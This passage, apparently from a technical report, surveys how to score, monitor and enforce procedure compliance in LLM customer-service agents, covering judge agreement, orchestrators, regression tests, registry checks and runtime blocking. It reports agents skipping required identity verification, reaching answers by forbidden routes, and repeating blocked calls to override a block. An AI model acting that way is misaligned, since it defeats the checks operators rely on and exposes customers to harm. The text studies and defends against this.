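
| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
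|---|---|---|
| Expert: pass | 23 | 4 |
| Expert: fail | 10 | 83 |

The judge and the expert agreed on 106 of the 120 runs, or 88.3%. Agreement was high partly because most runs failed; a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the expert 77.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, works out to 0.69.

The expert was stricter than the judge, upholding 95% of its failures but only 70% of its passes, so the errors don't suggest that an overly strict judge created the gap. If the same rates held for all the models, about 15 of the 329 runs that only the judge rejected should have passed, and about 35 of the 116 successful runs should have failed. This is a rough calculation. Yu and colleagues used these same 120 runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new ones. Only one expert reviewed the runs, so we can't tell how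 often two experts would disagree.

They also replaced the judge with GPT-6 Astra on 720 of the runs. The share passing both checks rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%, but the process verdict changed on 56 runs. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average, but GLM-5.1 went from 26 passes to 34, while GPT-5.4 went from 25 to 24. Changing the judge therefore widened the gap between the two models from one pass to ten.

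Judges can do better on a narrower question. Ma and colleagues' judge, which decides only whether a reply follows the same business logic as an expert's, agreed with 91.5% of 152 human labels (kappa 0.82). A second judge, which decides whether a reply that differs from the expert's would also solve the customer's problem, agreed with people 83% of the time. Cheaper models are more likely to mistake shared wording for consistency. When a customer asked whether it was possible to audit a single index, the expert asked what the customer meant, and the agent answered that it wasn't possible. A small scoring model rated the replies consistent because they shared several words, while the larger judge identified one as a question and the other as an answer.

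### Which checks need a judge

A program should decide anything that the trace records as data, and a judge should decide only what depends on meaning. For the flight booking and the bank's dispute procedure, the division might look like this:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Did the agent call a tool that exists and that it may use? | program |
| Did Authenticate succeed before the agent changed anything? | program |
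| Does the submitted order match the flight, date and price the customer confirmed? | program |
| Did the customer agree, if the reply was "I suppose so, but is there anything earlier?" | judge |
| Did the agent explain that the bank needs written confirmation, and give the address? | judge, with a program to check the address |
| Did the agent promise a refund that the bank has not approved? | judge |

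Companies can record some of the information that the judge would otherwise have to infer from the conversation. A "Confirm this trip" button shows clearly whether the customer agreed. Recording disclosures with a tool is less reliable. CXBench's banking agents have a tool for logging a required notice, but a log entry doesn't prove that the customer received the notice, so a person or model still has to read the message.

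When scoring requires an LLM judge, evaluators should give it one specific requirement at a time and have it cite the message that supports its verdict, so that a person can check the verdict. They should then compare its verdicts with those of at least two people, on conversations that were not used to write the judge's instructions.

They should also expect its alarms to become less reliable as the agent improves and violations become rarer. The CXBench judge caught 89% of the runs that the expert failed, but it also failed 4 of the 27 (15%) that the expert passed. In 1,000 conversations with 50 real violations, a judge with those error rates would flag about 45 of the violations and 141 compliant conversations, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The 15% comes from only 27 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 32%. Even at 6%, more than half of the alarms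 would be false, so a person should review flagged conversations before anyone counts them as violations.

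## Using the scores on a deployed agent

A company can score an agent before deploying it and after every change to the flow, the tools or the model. Once the agent is deployed, the company can also score the logs of real conversations. A bad score should lead to a fix, and for some errors the only adequate fix is software that checks each API call before it runs.

### Testing before release

A release test should include conversations that go wrong as well as ones that go smoothly, as JourneyBench (Balaji et al., January 2026) shows. JourneyBench has 703 test conversations: 232 for an online shop, 230 for loan applications and 241 for a telecom company.

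A language model drew procedure graphs for ten domains, and five contact-centre agents independently reviewed each one. They answered yes or no to three questions: whether the flow was logical, whether its descriptions and inputs were consistent, and whether its difficulty was appropriate. Balaji and colleagues accepted a graph only if all five reviewers answered yes to all three. Four graphs passed, and the benchmark uses three of them. This strict review probably means the procedures are sensible, but they are still invented, and no company has had to use them.

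A program then lists every path through each graph and turns each path into three types of test conversation. In the first, the customer has all the necessary information and every tool works. In the second, the customer lacks something, such as a customer ID. In the third, a tool returns an error. For the last two, the expected sequence leaves out the calls that are no longer possible.

A conversation scores zero if any call is missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its score is the share of argument values that are correct. Balaji and colleagues call the average across conversations the User Journey Coverage Score, although it gives no partial credit for covering most of the journey.

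Plans A, B and C would all score zero, as would an agent that booked the right flight after one unnecessary airport lookup. The six flight-booking calls take seven inputs, so an agent that made them in the right order but passed the wrong trip ID to OrderTrip would score 6/7, or 0.86. A company using this score should therefore check the arguments of payment and booking calls separately.

Balaji and colleagues compared two ways of giving an agent its procedure. One puts the whole procedure and every tool into a single long prompt. The other uses an orchestrator, a program that tracks the current step and shows the model only that step's instructions and tools. After each tool result, the orchestrator determines the next step and replaces the prompt.

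| Model | One long prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

With the orchestrator, GPT-4o-mini did better than the larger GPT-4o did with the long prompt. For these two models, the entire gain came from conversations in which something went wrong:

| Type of conversation | GPT-4o, long prompt | GPT-4o, step by step | GPT-4o-mini, long prompt | GPT-4o-mini, step by step |
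|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| The customer lacks information | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |

A company that tested only the smooth conversations would have concluded that the orchestrator made no difference.

In one example, the customer verification tool failed, and the customer asked about a service outage before being verified. With the long prompt, GPT-4o looked up the outage even though the procedure required verification first. With the orchestrator, GPT-4o-mini had no outage tool at that step and said it couldn't help. That response is correct under this procedure, but a telecom company might well decide to let anyone ask about an outage.

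Part of the improvement comes from the orchestrator following the same graph that the score is based on, an advantage that FLAP's decoding also had. All four models date from 2024. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which sells this kind of system. They report that their orchestrator handles more than 6,000 calls a day for clients and meets policy requirements, but they don't publish a compliance rate.

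A later study, *One Step at a Time* (2026), found a similar effect by counting runs in which an agent gave the correct answer without carrying out the procedure. With the whole procedure in the prompt, this happened in 2.1% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Revealing one step at a time reduced it to between 0.2% and 0.3%, though the paper acknowledges that this is partly structural. Results were much worse in one domain, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers. There, 31% to 49% of the correct answers came from runs that used none of the required verification tools, and the figure for one frontier model was 48%.

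### Retesting after a change

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting after any change to the prompt, knowledge base, tools or model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests covering core workflows and past failures. A program runs the set after each change and compares the results with the previous version's.

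If the company changes a flow, it has to change the reference too. Suppose it adds a step that recommends travel insurance before checkout. Under the old gold plan, an agent that follows the new flow is marked as making a surplus call, while one that ignores it gets a perfect score. Before running the tests, the evaluator should update the dependency graph and then the affected gold plans.

An overall average can miss a serious regression. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which tests to run, compares results for groups of related cases, which it calls slices. For customer service, the natural slices are the intents. Suppose a company tests ten intents 20 times each, before and after a change:

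| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| The other nine intents | 170 of 180 | 173 of 180 |
| All intents | 190 of 200 | 185 of 200 |

Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent runs, gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. For the total, that probability is about 40%, so the drop could easily be chance. For cancellations, it is about 0.3%, which is still small after allowing for the ten intents the company looked at. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a tool, agentrial, that automates this kind of comparison.

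Renaming a tool may look too trivial to need a test. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that it can more than double the error rate. They gave two small open models about 1,000 requests and varied the tool definitions, always leaving one correct tool available. They also tested versions of the models with five published methods for reducing hallucination. The table shows how often the models chose an incorrect or nonexistent tool, with and without one of these methods, the training method from *Gorilla*:

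| Change to the tools | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama with Gorilla training | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen with Gorilla training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 13.2% | 19.4% | 9.1% |
| Equivalent tool with a new name | 50.4% | 58.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Rewritten description | 31.6% | 34.5% | 29.4% | 33.2% |
| Extra tools with similar names | 38.0% | 42.3% | 36.0% | 41.3% |

The training improved results with the original tools but worsened them after each of these changes. The other four methods followed the same pattern, and every one raised the models' average error rate over the six configurations. When a method corrected the choice of tool for one request, there was also a 37% to 50% chance that it introduced an error on a related request needing a different tool.

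Qi and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to use particular tool names. When asked to name a tool without seeing a list, the models tended to give the same name each time. Errors increased when the real list conflicted with that tendency, and the five methods strengthened the tendency. Their method, EscapeGuard, detects such a conflict inside the model and increases the model's attention to the current tool definitions. After a name change, it reduced Llama's error rate from 50.4% to 8.6%. However, it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company using a closed model through an API doesn't have.

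Larger commercial models may handle new tool names better, but a company can easily check by rerunning its tests before it releases the change. If the agent keeps calling the old name, the company can register it as an alias for the new tool. Using an alias differs from guessing what an invented name means, because someone has decided in advance that the old and new names are equivalent.

Past failures also make good tests, but they are hard to reproduce because the model may answer differently and the data has changed. *Chronicle* (2026) records a failed run and replays it, running new code for the parts a developer chooses and taking everything else from the recording. If an agent issued a refund twice, a developer could add a check for duplicates and replay the run to confirm that the check stops the second refund. But if the model's replies come from the recording, the test covers only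 the surrounding software. The developer needs a separate test with the live model to see whether the agent still tries to issue the refund twice.

### Scoring logged conversations

A program can apply the call-based scores to every conversation if the log records the customer's messages, every call with its arguments and result, and the versions of the model, prompt, flow and tool definitions in use at the time. Without the flow version, an evaluator may judge a March conversation by a rule that took effect in April.

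The log should also keep calls that the software refused to run. If the software blocks every call to a tool that doesn't exist, the API hallucination rate among completed calls is always zero. The rate among attempted calls shows whether the model is getting worse and how often customers have to wait while it tries again.

People and LLM judges can review only some conversations, and the violation rate they measure depends on which ones they review. Suppose a program flags 500 of 10,000 conversations. Reviewers read all 500 and find 200 real violations. They also read a random 500 of the other 9,500 and find ten. Combining the two samples gives 210 violations in 1,000 conversations, or 21%. That is far too high an estimate for all 10,000 conversations, because half of the reviewed conversations were chosen for looking suspicious.

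The ten violations in the random sample represent about 190 among all the unflagged conversations, so the best estimate is 390 violations in 10,000 conversations, or 3.9%. Because the random sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.0% to 5.5%. The sample also shows that the program missed nearly half of the violations, which could not be learned from the flagged conversations alone.

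The company can detect gradual deterioration with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which agentrial also includes. A CUSUM adds up small excesses that would look like chance on any one day. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and normally breaks the flow in 20 of them. The company allows five more for ordinary variation. Each day, it adds the number of violations above 25 to a running total, or subtracts the shortfall if there are fewer than 25, but never lets the total fall below zero. It investigates when the total exceeds 20.

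| Day | Conversations with a violation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 |
| 2 | 29 | 4 |
| 3 | 31 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 | 33 | 23 |

A common type of alarm goes off when a day's count is at least three standard deviations above normal, which here means 34 or more. None of these days reaches that threshold, but the running total triggers an alarm on day 5. An alarm may also mean that customers have started asking for different things, so the company should compare results for the same intent before blaming the agent.

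### From a bad score to a remedy

Each score narrows down the cause, but most have at least two plausible explanations that require different fixes. The middle column lists what to check first.

| Bad score | What to check | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | Do the same requests work with another provider or a higher length limit? | Fix the prompt template, parser or limit |
| Invented tools | Does a real tool do what the agent wanted? | If so, give it a clearer name or an alias. If not, tell the agent how to decline |
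| Invented arguments or values | Could the agent have found the right value? | Enforce the schema, list the valid values, or reject IDs that no tool returned |
| Missing calls | Does the flow mention them? | Add them to the flow, or have the software make the call automatically |
| Surplus calls | Do they belong to another flow? | Show only the relevant flow, or mark harmless calls as optional |
| High sequence distance, but the right calls | Does the company care about the order? | Accept the other order, or enforce the required one |
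| API violations | Where did the agent get the missing input? | Accept values from the customer, and reject guesses |
| Flow violations | Do they cluster at one step? | Rewrite that step, or reveal one step at a time |
| Repeated calls | What did the first call return? | Make the error message clearer, limit retries, or add idempotency keys |
| Right outcome, failed process check | Which requirement did the agent miss? | Make it a prerequisite of the final action |

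Suppose an agent calls FindFlight without calling GetAirports in 100 conversations. The API violation rate counts all 100 the same way. If the customer typed an airport code in 80 of them, the rule is too strict for those conversations, and the company should change the reference. In the other 20, the agent guessed the code, and the tool should reject any code that came from neither the customer nor GetAirports.

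Developers should make one change at a time so they can tell which change helped. After each change, they should rerun the whole set of tests, including those for intents that already worked, because fixing one request may make the agent worse at another, as in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

### Checking calls against the registry

Some remedies stop a bad call before it runs. The simplest is to confirm in the registry that the tool exists and that the arguments fit its definition. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, argues that this check must come before any permission check. A permission check might look up whether a tool is high-risk and whether the customer has authorized its use, but an invented tool has no such record. If the software runs every call it doesn't explicitly reject, the call to the invented tool goes through.

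To measure how often models make such calls, Iyer sent each of ten models 60 requests designed to provoke errors, once through each of two interfaces. One enforced the tools' schemas, and the other let the model write its own JSON. The 1,200 attempts produced 322 hallucinated calls. Most had invalid arguments, and 37 used invented tools, 34 of them through the raw JSON interface. Larger models didn't always hallucinate less. With raw JSON, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, hallucinated on 55% of requests, as often as Llama 3.1-8B.

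These rates don't apply to ordinary customers because the requests were adversarial. The check rejected all 322 hallucinated calls, but it was certain to, because Iyer used the same registry to identify them.

A call can also pass all four parts and still be wrong. In a separate test, Iyer wrote 400 calls that used one tool's name with another tool's arguments, and 61 of them passed because the two tools had compatible inputs. A call to FindHotel passes even when the customer wants a flight, and so does a call to OrderTrip before the customer has confirmed.

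The registry itself can cause errors when it combines tools from several systems. A booking system and a customer database might each have a tool called "get_customer", and software that picks the first one may query the wrong system. Iyer's extended check rejects an ambiguous name until the agent specifies the system. It also compares a fingerprint of the tool's current definition with that of the definition the agent saw, and rejects the call if they differ. A company that updates a tool while customers are talking to the agent needs this protection.

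### Checking the procedure before a call runs

A program can also check a procedure rule during a conversation if a partial trace can permanently violate the rule. Elkoussy and Perez call such a rule enforceable. Before each call, their software adds the proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rule. If none could, the software intervenes.

| Rule | When a violation becomes certain |
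|---|---|
| Never call FindHotel | When the agent proposes FindHotel |
| Call Confirm before OrderTrip | When the agent proposes OrderTrip without an earlier Confirm |
| Call OrderTrip at most once | When the agent proposes it a second time |
| Call OrderTrip within three calls of CreateTrip | After three calls without it |
| Order every trip eventually | Only when the conversation ends |

Software can't block a call under the last rule, because the agent could always place the order next. A company can often rewrite such a rule so that software can enforce it. For example, software can't tell whether the agent has broken the rule "the agent must give the customer the bank's address" until the conversation ends. If the company changes the rule to "the agent must give the address before it files the dispute", the software can block the call that files the dispute when the agent hasn't yet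 given the address.

Elkoussy and Perez compared three settings on their arithmetic tasks. In the first, they only scored the finished runs. In the second, the software blocked calls that broke a rule and sent the model a warning. In the third, it also ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: no checks | Compliance: warnings | Compliance: runs ended | Correct answers: no checks | Correct answers: warnings | Correct answers: runs ended |
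|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
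| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez write that ending runs was the worst setting for four models, but their compliance figures show this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Ending runs gave the fewest correct answers for five models.

Warnings also reduced the number of correct answers from five models. The average still rose by 1.9 points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 23 points, perhaps because it had been reaching correct answers by a forbidden route and couldn't find the permitted one. In customer service, losing some bookings may be worthwhile if the agent would otherwise make them without authentication. It makes less sense for a rule that only sets the order of harmless questions.

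The warning setting also lets the model override a block. If the model's next call is exactly the same as the blocked one, the software treats the repeat as deliberate and runs it. Models did this after only about 2% of warnings, but a company should remove the override for any rule that protects customers.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Elkoussy and Perez point out that it may leave a transaction half finished, for example when an agent has created a trip but not ordered it and the airline is still holding the seat. The software should then cancel the trip or pass the conversation to a staff member, who needs to see what the agent has already done.

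Another approach is to have a second model review each action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tested this on SOPBench tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reviewer kept 98% of runs within the rules, but only 24% of runs succeeded because it blocked so many legitimate actions. The coded rules raised far fewer false alarms. On recorded runs from 23 models, they wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% in the worst case. A reviewing model doesn't always block this much, and the one in Huyut's simulated bank reduced violations without a collapse in performance. A company should measure how many correct actions its checks block as well as how many wrong ones.

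### What operators publish

A few operators publish error rates for live agents, but they define errors in different ways. The most detailed figures come from *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study of a customer-support chat agent. In a comparison covering 747 reviewed interactions, 25.9% of those in the control group had at least one consultation error, compared with 9.3% of those handled by the newly trained agent. A separate review of 722 conversation segments found critical errors in 0.7%, below the operator's limit of 5%. After launch, reviewers recorded errors of any severity in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.1%.

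*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that 89.5% of a live agent's sessions passed review, compared with 79.0% for the older system it was replacing. Each figure comes from 1,508 sessions, but customers reached the two systems by different routes, so the older one may have received harder questions. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that directs customers in a regulated field to the right team. It gives no separate compliance rate, stating only that satisfaction, compliance and accuracy "consistently exceeded 75–80%".

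Other figures measure convenience, and an agent that skips authentication would improve some of them. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that over three months' use of an assistant for financial advisers, the share of requests that advisers had to retry fell from 28% to 9%, and the share they abandoned fell from 35% to 14%. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), the company cut the time its staff spend on each case by 64%.

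No operator appears to have published how often a live customer-service agent calls tools before meeting their prerequisites, calls tools that don't exist, or acts without a required confirmation. Outsiders therefore can't compare how well deployed agents follow procedures, or check whether benchmark results predict what happens to customers.

Failures that become public tend to involve what an agent said. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts are holding businesses responsible when their chatbots invent a policy. Scores based on tool calls can't detect this, because an agent can promise a refund without calling a tool. Simple text filters can also miss problems in what an agent says. An earlier version of the assistant in *ToolRLA* told an adviser that a client who had withdrawn $500,000 might be losing confidence, and suggested monitoring her emotional state. The reply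 broke the firm's compliance standards but passed a keyword check for forbidden promises and recommendations.

### Which errors can have an acceptable rate

A threshold makes sense for errors that cost little and are easy to notice and reverse. If 2% of conversations include an unnecessary lookup, the company can compare the cost of the lookups with the cost of a fix and may reasonably do nothing. If the agent cancelled a ride without authentication in 2% of conversations, that would be 200 in every 10,000, and each could let a stranger cancel someone's ride.

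Testing alone can't show that an error never happens. If an agent makes no unauthenticated cancellations in 3,000 independent tests, its true error rate is probably below one in 1,000 (with 95% confidence). At 10,000 cancellations a month, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean about ten unauthenticated cancellations. If the company can't accept an error even at this rate, the tool itself has to reject the call that would cause it.

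| Error | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Repeated or unnecessary lookup | Set a limit based on cost and waiting time |
| Harmless questions in an unusual order | Accept |
| Unreadable output or an invented tool | Never run the call, and set a limit for attempts |
| Invented booking or flight ID | Reject any ID that doesn't come from the customer or a tool |
| Missing legal notice | Have the software send fixed wording before the action |
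| Wrong or misleading explanation | Set a low limit, review a random sample, and correct cases individually |
| Action without authentication or confirmation | Make it impossible |
| Duplicate payment or booking | Make it impossible with idempotency keys |
| Refund above the permitted amount | Make it impossible, and send exceptions to staff |

A company can prevent unauthenticated cancellations by having Authenticate return a short-lived code that CancelRide requires. The company's server must check that the code is genuine and belongs to that customer, since a model could otherwise make one up. This turns a business rule into a data dependency, and it works even if the model changes or a customer talks the agent into ignoring its instructions. The guarantee covers only what the software checks, so it won't help if Authenticate accepts a stolen password.

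Misleading explanations are the hardest case because software can't recognize all of them and some do serious harm. A company can reduce the risk by using approved text for prices, deadlines and refund terms, and by sending unusual questions to staff.

If a company limits how often an error may occur, it should set the limit before testing and compare it with the upper end of the margin of error, not the average. The support agent with critical errors in 0.7% of segments met its 5% limit even by this stricter test, because the upper end of its range was 1.6%. That limit may be too high, though, since it would permit 50 critical errors in every 1,000 segments. Limits should also apply to each intent separately, so that thousands of successful order lookups can't offset a handful of bad refunds.

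Every block or handover creates work for someone. If the software wrongly stops 1% of 10,000 daily conversations, 100 customers a day need help from a person. From 1 January 2027, California law will require businesses to try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company therefore has to plan its staffing and its blocking rules together.
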